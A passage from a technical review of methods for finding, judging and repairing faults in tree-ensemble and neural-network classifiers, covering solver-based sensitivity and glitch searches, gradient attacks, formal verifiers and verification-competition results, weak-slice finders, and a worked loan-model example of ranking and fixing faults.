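Devos and colleagues' program, Veritas, builds combinations of leaves one tree at a time, always extending the most promising partial combination. It scores a partial combination by adding the value of the best leaf still possible in each remaining tree, so the score is never lower than what the combination could reach. If Veritas stops early, it can report both an upper limit and the best input found so far. In 12,600 calculations on handwritten digits, it matched Chen and colleagues' best limit in less time in 98% of cases, and was more than 1,000 times faster in 59%. Veritas can also compare two inputs, which is what checking sensitivity requires, but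 finding a glitch requires comparing three.

Ahmad and colleagues' sensitivity tool, SensPB, uses pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are limits on weighted sums of yes/no variables. It encodes two copies of the ensemble and requires their inputs to match on every feature outside the chosen set. It also requires one copy to output a confident positive and the other a confident negative. SensPB scales the leaf values and rounds them to whole numbers, always in the direction that makes such a flip easier to find. This means that if the solver finds no flip, the original ensemble has none.

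Because of the rounding, a reported pair can fall slightly short of the requested confidence. Ahmad and colleagues asked for probabilities of at least 0.65 and at most 0.35. With their settings, the actual values could be about 0.63 and 0.37, so the label still changes.

They compared SensPB with an ordinary logical encoding and with Veritas, allowing an hour per feature. The table gives average times in seconds.

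| Model | Trees | SensPB | Logical encoding | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, standard | 20 | 6 | 57 | 198 |
| Cod-RNA, standard | 80 | 8 | 106 | 346 |
| Handwritten digits, robust | 50 | 15 | Timed out | Timed out |
| ijcnn1 | 60 | 331 | Timed out | Out of memory |
| Higgs, standard | 100 | 1,188 | Timed out | Timed out |

SensPB also timed out on some features of the last two models. The comparison puts Veritas at a disadvantage, because Ahmad and colleagues used it to find the largest possible difference between two scores, while SensPB only had to determine whether a large enough difference exists. The comparison with the logical encoding is fairer, since Z3 solved both versions. The gain there comes from how Ahmad and colleagues wrote the constraints, so Z3's poor results on glitches may be due as much to the encoding as to the solver.

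Varshney and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with their program SViM, which again uses Gurobi and the constraints of Kantchelian and colleagues. They added constraints that the existing ones already imply, so that the solver doesn't have to derive them. In the loan model, for example, if only income may vary, both applicants must reach the same leaf of the debt tree, so the whole difference in score must come from the two income trees.

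On 1,290 sensitivity questions with a one-hour limit, SViM never timed out, while SensPB timed out 205 times and the original encoding 153 times. On average, SViM was about five times as fast as SensPB and eight times as fast as the original encoding. It can also favour realistic inputs.

### What a result proves

A counterexample is a specific set of inputs, so anyone can confirm it by scoring those inputs with the original classifier. This is worth doing because solvers have limited numerical precision. Kantchelian and colleagues, for instance, place inputs 0.0001 away from a threshold, which could put an input on the wrong side of another threshold within that distance. A confirmed counterexample proves that the fault exists on the response surface, even if no real case ever falls there.

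**A proof of absence** covers every possible input, but only for the kind of fault the solver was set to search for. When Vikriti proves that a feature has no such glitches, the feature may still have glitches of magnitude below 0.001, glitches that don't flip the label, or a single large jump with no recovery. The proof also depends on a correct translation of the trees. A completed search for the largest glitch proves that no larger one exists, under the same conditions.

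If the search **times out**, any glitch it has found is real, but a larger one may exist. Solvers such as Gurobi also compute an upper limit as they run. If that limit is only slightly above the largest glitch found, the result is almost as good as a finished search. Chandra and colleagues give no upper limits for their five unfinished searches.

Their breast-cancer example suggests the gap can be wide. The search of the 60-tree model stopped with a largest magnitude of 0.1. The glitch that the three oncologists judged to be an anomaly seems to come from the same model, but its magnitude on the 0-to-1 feature scale is at least 0.42 in probability, or 1.8 in log-odds.

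## How are faults searched for in neural networks?

A neural network's score can change everywhere on its response surface, unlike a tree ensemble's, which is constant within each of a finite number of boxes. The most useful guide for a search is therefore the gradient, which lists how fast the score rises or falls as each feature changes. A program with access to the network's weights can compute the whole gradient in one pass.

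### Following the gradient

The standard method, projected gradient descent, looks for a small change that flips a label:

1. Start at a real input, or at a random point near it.
2. Compute the gradient of the score.
3. Move every feature a small step in whichever direction pushes the score towards the cutoff.
4. If a feature is now further from the real input than the limit ε allows, move it back to the limit. This is the projection.
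5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the label flips or the steps run out, then try again from another start.

Suppose a bank's network uses income and debts, both scaled from 0 to 1. Near one applicant, the log-odds of repayment are 1.7 + 4 × income − 6 × debts. Each feature may change by up to 0.1, and the step size is 0.04.

| Step | Income | Debts | Probability of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.909 |
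| 1 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.870 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.818 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.786 |

The third step would have reached 0.48 and 0.42, but the projection stops it at 0.50 and 0.40. The bank lends at 0.80 or above, so the label has flipped. In a real network the slopes change along the way, so the program must recompute them at every step. Different starting points can also lead to different results.

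A serious search uses many starting points. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on an annual contest between programs that check neural networks. The designers of one test screened images by running 100 search steps from each of 1,000 starting points. Weak searches have misled researchers. Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, wrote that many models looked robust under weak attacks but had accuracy of essentially 0% under stronger ones.

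### When only scores or labels are visible

An outside tester often can't see the weights. If the classifier returns scores, the tester can estimate the score's slope for each feature by scoring two inputs, one with that feature slightly raised and one with it slightly lowered. Each step of the search then takes 48 scores for 24 features, but about 300,000 for an image with 150,528 pixel values.

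SobolBox, one of the programs in the contest, does most of its search without computing slopes. It spreads sample inputs evenly over the allowed region, picks the areas with the most extreme outputs, and refines the search there with general-purpose optimisation methods.

If the classifier returns only labels, the tester can start from two inputs with different labels, such as an approved applicant and a refused one. The tester checks the label halfway between them, keeps the half whose ends have different labels, and repeats. Ten halvings locate a label change to within a thousandth of the original distance. The tester then tries slightly different directions from the approved applicant and follows those in which the boundary is closer. Both searches also work on tree ensembles, whose output is constant within each region and so has no useful gradient.

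The contest allows a rough comparison between SobolBox and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program that uses projected gradient descent. On networks with 5 inputs that issue collision warnings to aircraft, SobolBox found 42 of the 47 known counterexamples and SuperSimple found 38. On sentence classifiers with 30 inputs, SobolBox found 203 of 662 and SuperSimple found all of them. SobolBox's lack of gradients seems to matter more as inputs are added, although the 20-second limit per question in the second test may also have lowered its count.

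### What a failed search leaves open

A search that finds no counterexample proves nothing, as a small network with three ReLU units shows:

s(x) = 2,000 × [ReLU(x − 0.3) − 2 × ReLU(x − 0.3005) + ReLU(x − 0.301)]

Suppose a classifier has one input, x, which runs from 0 to 1, and its score is 0 everywhere except between 0.3 and 0.301, where it rises to 1 and falls back. A gradient search that starts outside this spike never moves, because the slope there is exactly zero. A random start has a 0.1% chance of landing in the spike, and 1,000 random starts have only a 63% chance of finding it. The odds can be far worse with more input variables. *Property Testing of Computational Networks* (2025) constructs a ReLU network for which the chance that a random input gets a nonzero answer shrinks exponentially with the number of input variables.

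The contest includes a test with planted counterexamples that are meant to be hard for gradient searches. SuperSimple found none of them, while the most successful program found 45. SobolBox reports a network as safe if its search finds no sign of a violation. It gave two wrong verdicts on a set of image generators, apparently because it also missed counterexamples.

Measuring what a search misses requires knowing every fault in the region. *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier*, whose comparison of two copies appears in the first section, also finds them all for a third network. These are spiking networks, whose units exchange brief pulses. The input is a table of counts of sound activity in each 5-millisecond slot and frequency band. The smallest change in timing moves one count to the next slot, so the number of such changes is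 finite. The study tried all 725,070 of them for 100 recordings of spoken commands.

The label changed in 25,820 cases, or 3.56%:

| Change of label | Cases | Share of label changes |
|---|---|---|
| Right to wrong | 5,157 | 20% |
| Wrong to right | 9,031 | 35% |
| One wrong label to another | 11,632 | 45% |

Average accuracy rose from 84.00% on the original recordings to 84.54% on their neighbours because corrections outnumbered new errors. But 13 of the 84 recordings that the classifier labelled correctly had at least one neighbour that it mislabelled, and five of those 13 accounted for 93% of the new errors.

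The study then calculated how many of the 13 vulnerable recordings a partial search would have found. With 8,400 tries, an average of 100 for each correctly labelled recording, choosing changes at random would find 7.6 on average. Concentrating on the quarter of recordings where the top label had the narrowest lead over the second would find 9.4. Three ways of ranking changes by gradient found seven, seven and eight. One vulnerable recording had only one harmful change among 6,941. To find all 13 with the best of these rankings, a tester would have to try 73% of the possible changes.

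The gradient result is only weak evidence against projected gradient descent. The rankings used slopes computed only at the original recording. The pulses also switch on and off abruptly, so the program had to use smoothed substitutes for the true slopes. An iterative search that recomputed the slopes at each step might have done better.

The study also found a fault by reversing the order of the recordings within each batch, without altering the recordings themselves. This changed 531 of 9,981 labels, although a recording's label should not depend on what else is in the batch. The software was mixing signals from different recordings at two points in the network, and keeping them separate there removed all 531 changes.

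### Coverage-guided testing

A search that finds no faults doesn't prove that there are none, so testers need another way to decide when to stop. Software engineers often measure coverage, the share of a program's code that their tests have run. In 2017, DeepXplore adapted this measure to neural networks as "neuron coverage", the share of units that at least one test input activates. Coverage-guided tools repeatedly change inputs and keep the changed inputs that activate new units.

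In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues found that increasing neuron coverage led to fewer detected defects and less natural test inputs. The three-unit network above shows one weakness of the measure. The single input x = 0.9 activates all three units, so coverage is 100%, but the score there is 0 and the test misses the spike. An active unit can contribute any positive amount, and the fault depends on how these amounts combine.

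Fuzzing, or automatically trying many altered inputs, is still used as one component of larger tools. Of the 13 programs in the 2026 contest, only ACT, from the University of New South Wales, has fuzzing among its listed methods. ACT finished tenth in the main track but entered only about half of the tests.

### Proof by bounding the score

To prove that a region contains no fault, a program has to cover every input in the region at once. Interval bound propagation starts with the range of each feature and calculates a range for every unit, layer by layer, ending with the score. Kohli and colleagues describe this as passing a box through the network.

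Take f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), with x between 0 and 2. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1, so its true range is 0 to 1. The interval calculation gives a wider one:

| Quantity | Calculated range |
|---|---|
| ReLU(x) | 0 to 2 |
| x − 1 | −1 to 1 |
| ReLU(x − 1) | 0 to 1 |
| f(x) | 0 − 1 = −1 to 2 − 0 = 2 |

The range is too wide because the calculation treats the two units as independent. An output of 2 would require x to be 2 in the first unit and at most 1 in the second.

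Suppose f must never exceed 1.5. This rule holds, but an upper limit of 2 is too loose to prove it. The limit doesn't disprove the rule either, since no input produces 2. The program has to return "unknown" or find a tighter limit.

**Splitting the input interval** is one way to tighten the output range. For x between 0 and 1, the same calculation gives the exact range, 0 to 1. For x between 1 and 2, it gives 0 to 2, which is still too wide. Cutting that interval in half gives 0.5 to 1.5 on each part, which proves the rule. But the computation grows quickly with the number of features. Halving the range of each of 24 features once creates nearly 17 million regions.

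**Linear bounds** avoid much of the splitting by keeping x in the formula. For x between 0 and 2, ReLU(x) is simply x. ReLU(x − 1) lies on or below the line x/2, which joins its values at the two ends. It also lies on or above a(x − 1) for any slope a between 0 and 1. Subtracting these lines from x gives

x/2 ≤ f(x) ≤ x − a(x − 1).

The left side is never below 0. The right side is largest at x = 2, where it equals 2 − a. Setting a = 0 gives an upper bound of 2, no better than before, but a = 1 gives an upper bound of 1, so the bounds match the true range. The contest's winner, α,β-CROWN, improves such bounds by gradient ascent.

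In larger networks, even the best lines usually leave a gap between the computed bound and the true value. α,β-CROWN then splits the problem by branch and bound, as the tree solvers do. It can consider separately the inputs that switch a ReLU unit on and those that switch it off. The unit is exactly linear in each case, so it needs no approximation. However, n undecided units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off states.

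A complete verifier always finishes with either a counterexample or a proof. Complete verification is NP-hard for neural networks too, as *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) proves, under a standard assumption about hard problems, that no exact method can be efficient on all networks, even after a little random noise is added to their weights.

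### How far verifiers reach

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 16 main test sets. The contest grew to 11 teams and 24 main sets in 2026, with 3,373 questions about networks of a few hundred to 138 million parameters (adjustable numbers). Most of the questions concern robustness around a given input, and others concern whether an output stays within safe limits or follows a monotonicity rule.

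α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 questions correctly, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Nearly a third of all the questions concern the small sentence classifiers, and it solved every one of those. On the rest its success rate was 91%. The table gives its results on some of the test sets.

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Proofs | Counterexamples | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision warnings | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
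| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Malware detection | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 4,000 | 121 | 29 | 0 |
| Photographs, VGGNet-16 | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Photographs, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photographs, small transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

A network's size alone doesn't determine how hard it is to check. Questions about the largest network posed no difficulty, while 77 of 200 questions about the transformers, which have about 1/2,000 as many parameters, remained unanswered. Some of the questions about the large network allow only one pixel to change, while those about the transformers allow every pixel value to change by 1/255 of its range. Transformers also contain more complicated operations than ReLU.

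The undecided shares overstate how often a verifier fails on a typical image, because the designers removed easy questions from the CIFAR-100 and transformer sets. A fairer figure comes from a trial of six networks trained to be provably robust, each with 10,000 test images. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5% of the images overall and 14% for the worst network. The figure for ordinary networks could be quite different.

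Vibecheck came second, answering 3,108 questions without error. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

### Can a verifier be wrong?

Verifiers can have bugs, and a false proof may go unnoticed. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The test is unlikely to expose a false proof, because its designers had already removed the images for which they could find a counterexample. There is reason to be cautious about ACT's results, since it also gave ten wrong or unsupported verdicts on other tests.

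The planted counterexamples address this problem because a program that reports a proof for a question containing one must be wrong. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) proposes a way to generate questions whose answers are known from mathematics, without relying on a verifier.

Rounding causes a subtler problem. Many verifiers reason about exact numbers, but a running network rounds its results at every step, so the verifier and the network can disagree near a cutoff. In earlier contests, a counterexample could lie slightly outside the permitted region, so one program could correctly prove a rule while another got credit for a counterexample to it. The 2026 rules require counterexamples to satisfy the input limits exactly. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on the software that runs the network.

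### Searching for glitches

Verifiers can also test rules about how the score changes. In one of the contest's additional sets, four programs found monotonicity violations in all 50 questions about aircraft-warning networks. Ladner and colleagues don't describe the rule, so it is unclear whether these violations are errors.

*veriFIRE* (2026) describes a monotonicity check for a network that detects wildfires. The check adds a layer in front of the detector that takes one number, the fire's intensity, and produces an image by adding a fire of that intensity to a fixed background. The verifier then has to search over only one input, although the detector still receives a whole image. This also keeps the images plausible, which a free search over all the pixels would not.

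Searching for glitches in neural networks would be a natural next step. Chandra and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they already had promising results, but no such search seems to have been published by early December 2026. It is therefore unknown how common glitches are in trained networks.

Existing tools could probably search neural networks for glitches. The verifier would need three copies of the network, as in Vikriti's search of tree ensembles. The conditions for a glitch are linear when its minimum magnitude is fixed, so they suit the same methods as robustness if the score is the network's raw output. The contest's old file format could not express questions about several copies of a network, but the version introduced in 2026 can.

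A simple test, similar to the threshold scan for trees, can also check a ReLU network exactly along one line. As one feature changes, the raw output follows straight pieces joined at bends, which a program can calculate layer by layer. The program then needs to evaluate the output only at the bends and the two ends. If the output both rises and falls along the line, the line contains a glitch.

The three-unit network's output bends at 0.3, 0.3005 and 0.301, where its values are 0, 1 and 0. The scan therefore finds the spike, which 1,000 random starts would miss more than a third of the time. The spike's magnitude is 1/0.001 = 1,000. Like the threshold scan, this scan covers only one line at a time.

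## Which of the faults found matter in use?

A solver or a gradient search can report a fault anywhere on the response surface, including where no real case will fall. Some testers treat a counterexample that resembles no real case as a false alarm. Others answer that attackers, changing populations and unusual customers do produce such inputs.

### The case for ignoring them

Automatic test generators often produce inputs that make no sense. Dola (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, found that three methods for testing neural networks all produced many invalid inputs, which inflated the coverage figures. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, found that automatic checks accepted 84% of generated inputs. But generating an input sometimes changed its correct label, so a tester could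 count a right answer as an error. The problem may be worse for tabular data. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review, cites a study in which up to 99% of generated examples broke constraints that real records obey.

Even a possible input may not deserve much attention if it is rare enough. Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Density-based interpretable hypercube region partitioning for mixed numeric and categorical data* that predictions in regions with very little data may be inherently unreliable, so an error there doesn't necessarily mean the classifier is deficient. They suggest that if a model predicts consumer spending, errors on middle-class customers may be more worrying than errors on millionaires.

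### The case for taking them seriously

Attackers choose their inputs, so an input's rarity in past data is a poor guide to whether they will use it. In *Boundary on the Table* (2025), attacks on several credit-card approval models succeeded 96% to 100% of the time. These rates probably overstate the danger from real applicants. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) acknowledges that its own simulated attacks on loan models do not fully reflect what borrowers can realistically change, what they would gain from it or what lenders verify.

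The population a classifier is used on can also change. A bank that starts advertising to students will receive applications that fall in a region of the input space where it had no training data. Ackerman and colleagues suggest that error rates may be relatively high in such regions, though they did not test this.

*Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* provides the best evidence that faults in sparse regions can involve realistic inputs. It checks an earthquake model against the rule that ground far from a river does not spread sideways. The solver found a counterexample on almost flat ground 2.501 km from a river, where the model gave a 54% probability of spreading. The training data, from Christchurch in New Zealand, contain no case of spreading in that region, but such a site could exist. The error is mild, though, because the probability is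 barely above 50% and the site seems to lie only a metre beyond the rule's limit.

An impossible input is therefore a much weaker warning than one that could occur but has not yet. But an impossible input to a tree ensemble may share its box with possible ones, as with the breast-cancer glitch, so a tester should look for possible inputs in that box before discarding the counterexample. Unrealistic examples may also help with repairs. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that training on them sometimes protected models as well as training on realistic ones, and sometimes helped only a little.

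### Searching close to the data

According to *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), testers often judge realism after a search, by measuring how far each input has moved or by looking at it. Varshney and colleagues build realism into the search itself. In their handwritten-digit example, an ordinary solver does not favour the recognisable pair of 3s over the pair of meaningless blobs, so they make it favour realistic inputs in two ways.

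**The frequency score** favours common feature values:

1. For each feature, the trees' thresholds divide the range into intervals.
2. The program calculates the share of training cases in each interval.
3. For each input, it multiplies the shares for all the features, then multiplies the results for the two inputs.
4. The solver looks for the sensitive pair with the highest product. It adds logarithms instead of multiplying, because it can only handle sums.

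If 30% of applicants fall in the same income interval as an input and 50% fall in the same debt interval, that input scores 0.15. With shares of 1% and 2%, it would score 0.0002.

Multiplying the shares is correct only if the features are independent. Suppose 40% of the people in a census file are husbands and 33% are women. The product is 13%, so female husbands would seem common even if the file contained none. One of Varshney and colleagues' improved results is a woman listed as a husband. The same record lists a doctorate but an education level of 13.5, on a scale where a bachelor's degree is 13.

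**Excluding empty boxes** rules out some of these combinations. A second solver looks for boxes that contain no training cases, starting with the simplest to describe. If no applicant in the data has both an income above $150,000 and debts above 60%, the program adds the constraint "income at most $150,000 or debts at most 60%". Varshney and colleagues allowed up to 1,500 such constraints, each with at most three comparisons.

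They then measured the distance from the data to the box containing each counterexample, ignoring the features that were free to change:

| Search | Average distance from the data |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 0.57 |
| Empty boxes excluded | 0.31 |
| Frequency score | 0.26 |
| Both | 0.17 |

Using both methods brought the counterexample closer than the unrestricted search did in about 87% of comparisons and moved it further away in 12%. In a test of the census model's sensitivity to sex, for example, the unrestricted search returned an 86-year-old who works 99 hours a week without pay. The data-aware search returned a 46-year-old who works 50 hours, and the distance fell from 0.99 to 0.11.

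A short distance does not guarantee a realistic person. The female husband is only 0.019 from her nearest training case, a man whose type of employer, education and race also differ from hers. If the features run from 0 to 1, the difference in sex alone should make the distance 1. Either her box also includes men, or the calculation leaves out categories such as sex.

In a diabetes model, raising a 21-year-old's blood pressure from 70 to 79, a distance of only 0.03, flips the label. But this patient and the nearest training case both have zeros for skin thickness and insulin, which presumably stand for missing measurements. The fault could still affect patients if the clinic continues to record missing values as zero.

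Analysts can also write constraints by hand, such as "years of employment cannot exceed age". In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), enforcing such constraints added little to the running time of attacks. But according to the review of attacks on tabular models, incomplete constraints let invalid examples through, and overly strict ones narrow the search too much.

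### What the exclusion can hide

If Chandra and colleagues are right that most glitches arise where training data are missing, excluding empty boxes removes the places where faults are most likely. When a search with these exclusions finds nothing, it proves only that the remaining space contains no such fault.

A box with no training cases may also contain future customers. If none of 10,000 training cases falls in a box chosen in advance, we can be 95% confident that at most about 0.03% of the population belongs there, or 300 people in a million applications. But the solver picks boxes because they are empty, so the true share could be higher.

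The frequency score avoids this problem if the program uses it only to rank pairs. A tester can first run an unrestricted search to learn whether the fault exists anywhere, then a data-aware search to learn how close it comes to real cases.

### Counting the affected regions

One realistic counterexample proves that a fault exists, but doesn't show whether it affects one applicant or thousands. Naik and colleagues' program, XCount, estimates how many boxes of a tree ensemble are sensitive to a chosen feature. A box is sensitive if changing only that feature, and crossing at most d thresholds, can change the output by more than G, where the user sets d and G.

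In their two-tree example, the chosen feature has thresholds at 3 and 4, and the other feature has thresholds at 2 and 3, which makes 3 × 3 = 9 boxes. They set d to 1 and G to 80. When the other feature is below 2, the output is 70 if the chosen feature is below 3, and −15 if it is between 3 and 4. These outputs differ by 85, so both boxes are sensitive. No other neighbouring boxes differ by more than 80, so only 2 of the 9 boxes are sensitive.

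With d = 1, XCount in effect counts every box that borders on a large jump, including jumps that are intended or that don't change the label. Naik and colleagues set G to 2 in most of their tests. If the output is in log-odds, a change of 2 can move a probability from 0.27 to 0.73. It can also move one from 0.95 to 0.99, which would not affect most decisions.

XCount splits the count into smaller problems:

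1. It takes two settings of the chosen feature that are at most d thresholds apart, and removes the branches of each tree that these settings rule out.
2. It subtracts the output for one setting from the output for the other, and stores the result as a decision diagram, which is like a tree but stores identical branches only once.
3. It uses the diagram to count the combinations of the other features for which the difference exceeds G.
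4. It repeats this for every such pair of settings and combines the results.

XCount keeps a random sample of the sensitive boxes and removes repeats, because adding the counts would include a box twice if it had a sensitive neighbour on each side. Whenever the sample gets too large, XCount discards about half of it and halves the sampling rate. If it ends with 5,000 boxes at a rate of 1 in 1,024, the estimate is 5.12 million.

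The user also chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ. The estimate is between 1 − ε and 1 + ε times the true count with probability at least 1 − δ. Naik and colleagues set both ε and δ to 0.1. Their formula limits the sample to 12 × ln(24/δ)/ε² boxes, or about 6,600 at those settings, unless the number of smaller problems is extremely large. Where an exact count was available, 99% of the estimates were within 10% of it.

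They tested XCount on 3,194 problems from ten data sets, with 30 minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory for each:

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| XCount | 1,552 |
| Ganak, a general-purpose exact counter | 721 |
| ApproxMC, a general-purpose approximate counter | 579 |
| One decision diagram for the whole ensemble | 153 |

XCount solved more than twice as many problems as Ganak but still failed on just over half of them. It finished fewer than half of the problems with more than 400 thresholds, and Hall's credit model can have up to 9,450 thresholds.

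### Regions, volume and people

Naik and colleagues imagine a regulator who allows a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1% of the input space. With ε = 0.1, the estimate would have to be 0.9% or less to show that the model meets this limit. But a share of boxes is a poor measure of how many people a fault affects, because boxes differ in size and in how many people they contain.

Ackerman and colleagues distinguish a region's volume from its share of the records. They calculate volume by dividing the region's length along each feature by that feature's full range, then multiplying the results. The loan model's strip, where applicants with light debts and incomes between $50,000 and $50,400 are denied loans, shows how much the two measures can differ. Suppose incomes run from zero to $200,000, debts run from zero to 100% of income, and 0.1% of applicants fall in this part of the strip.

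| Share that the strip takes up | Original model and data | After adding a harmless threshold at $80,000 | After adding one applicant who earns $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 17% | 12.5% | 17% |
| Volume | 0.08% | 0.08% | 0.003% |
| Applicants | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A developer could therefore meet the regulator's limit by adding thresholds that change almost nothing. Volume also depends heavily on extreme cases. In an example from Ackerman and colleagues, the highest income in the data is $200,000. Adding one person with an income of $1 million leaves about 80% of the space empty. They suggest first removing roughly the most isolated 1% of cases, but those may include the rare customers a bank worries about.

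The share of applicants is usually the most useful of the three. A tester can estimate it without XCount by taking a representative sample of real applicants, scanning the chosen feature for each one, and counting how many scores change by more than G. However, this share reflects past applicants, so it can miss new customers and people who seek out the fault.

### Starting from known errors

Weak-slice finders start with labelled cases and search for groups, called slices, in which the classifier makes unusually many errors. They don't need a rule about the task, so they can find errors that break no known rule, such as poor predictions for young part-time workers.

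*PiML Toolbox for Interpretable Machine Learning Model Development and Diagnostics* (Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes software that several financial institutions use. Its WeakSpot test divides cases by one or two features and reports the groups with the largest errors. Allowing more features quickly makes the search unmanageable. With 24 features divided into ten intervals each, pairs of features define 27,600 possible groups, sets of three define 2 million and sets of four define 106 million. *HiBug2* (2025) tries to reduce this problem for images.

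Searching so many slices also produces false alarms. Testing 27,600 slices that have no real weakness at the usual 5% significance level would flag about 1,380 of them, so a tester should retest each flagged slice on new cases.

Images have no ready-made columns by which to divide them. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of X-ray classifiers that detect collapsed lungs partly from the chest drains used to treat them. These classifiers often fail on patients who do not have a drain yet. Domino converts images and text into comparable lists of numbers, groups similar images with similar errors, and describes each group in words. In 1,235 tests with known weak slices, it found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

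In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) start from a list of properties that safety experts care about, such as whether something partly hides a pedestrian. A second model labels each image with these properties, and its labelling mistakes can obscure a weakness in the classifier. Suppose the classifier misses 30% of partly hidden pedestrians and 5% of the others. If only 70% of the images labelled "partly hidden" really are, the observed error rate is 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 5% = 22.5%. Gannamaneni and colleagues reverse this calculation to recover the 30%. Their simpler correction assumes that the two models' mistakes are unrelated, but their experiments show that this is not always true.

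More recent methods are meant to make the slices easier to explain. *GH-ESD* (2025) proposes explanations for object detection errors, then tests them statistically. *CB-SLICE* (2026) describes slices using concepts the model itself has learned, but requires training an additional model.

None of these methods can assess a region that has no labelled cases, because they have no errors to count there. Training cases are little help, since neural networks often fit them almost perfectly, as *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) points out. The methods can also miss narrow faults. Ten equal intervals between zero and $200,000 are each $20,000 wide, so the errors in a $400 strip would be outnumbered by correct decisions in the same interval. Weak-slice finders are therefore best at finding broad faults that affect many people, while solvers can also find narrow faults and faults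 in empty regions.

### Ranking three faults

Suppose the bank receives a million applications a year. It earns $2,000 on a repaid loan and loses $8,000 on a default, so lending is worthwhile if the probability of repayment is above 80%. Testers have found three faults:

- **The income strip.** The bank refuses everyone in the light-debt part of the strip, although 84% of them would repay. Each refusal costs the bank 0.84 × $2,000 − 0.16 × $8,000 = $400 on average.
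- **The blank debt field.** Because the model treats the placeholder −999 as light debts, applicants with heavy debts and incomes above $50,400 can get loans if the field is blank, although only 75% of them would repay. Each loan loses 0.25 × $8,000 − 0.75 × $2,000 = $500 on average.
- **The effect of sex.** An unrestricted search found that changing an applicant's sex flips the decision, but only for 86-year-olds who work 99 hours a week.

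| Fault | Cases a year by accident | Severity | Yearly loss | Ease of reaching it deliberately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income strip | 1,000 | $400 each | $400,000 | Easy, but there is no reason to |
| Blank debt field | 100 | $500 each | $50,000 | Very easy, and it pays |
| Effect of sex | None in the past year | Discrimination | None known | Hard, and of little use |

The bank should fix the blank field first and the income strip second. The strip causes the larger accidental losses, but the blank field becomes more expensive once another 700 people a year learn to leave it empty. That is a small number compared with the tens of thousands of applicants a bank this size may refuse because of their debts. People who exploit the fault may also be worse risks than one would expect from the 75%.

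The effect of sex ranks last only provisionally. No such applicants appeared among a million, which suggests there are at most about three a year if the population stays the same. But the fault shows that the model uses sex in at least some decisions, so the testers should run a data-aware search for the same effect. If they find it among ordinary applicants, it should move to the top of the list, because the bank's losses don't include the harm to those applicants.

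## What removes such faults, and at what cost?

The right repair depends on the cause. The bank's blank debt field is a coding fault, so the bank can keep the model unchanged and either make the form reject blanks or send those applicants to a loan officer. Replacing −999 with XGBoost's own code for a missing value is reliable only if some training cases lacked a debt ratio.

### Empty regions

The most direct way to repair a fault caused by missing data is to collect the data. Hall and Burt recommend this, but it can be slow and expensive. Suppose the bank wants to estimate the repayment rate in the income strip to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. If the rate is about 84%, it needs the outcomes of about 207 loans. Only one applicant in 1,000 falls in the strip, so the bank must wait for about 207,000 applications. It must also lend to people the model rejects to learn whether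 they would repay. If only 75% of them do, the bank loses about $100,000 on the 207 loans.

The bank can also decline to use the model for applicants far from the training data. The model's confidence can be high even for these applicants, so the bank needs a separate measure, such as the distance to the nearest training case. Loan officers then review anyone whose distance exceeds a set limit. If that happens for 0.1% of a million applicants a year, the officers review 1,000 extra cases. This works for broad gaps in the data but not for the strip, because an applicant who earns $50,200 is only $200 away from training cases at $50,000.

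### Wrong labels and small groups

If a wrong label caused the spike, someone can correct it and retrain the model. When there are too many labels to check, the alternative is to stop the model from fitting every one. XGBoost has a setting for this, the L1 penalty α. It moves G, the top half of the leaf-value formula, towards zero by α, and a leaf whose G is smaller than α gets the value zero. With λ = 1 and a starting probability of 0.5, the leaf values are:

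| Positive cases in the leaf | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 5 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1.92 | 1.88 | 1.73 | 1.54 |

At α = 1, a single mislabelled case has no effect, but at α = 5, four correctly labelled cases have no effect either. The harm is therefore mainly to small groups, and it hardly changes overall accuracy.

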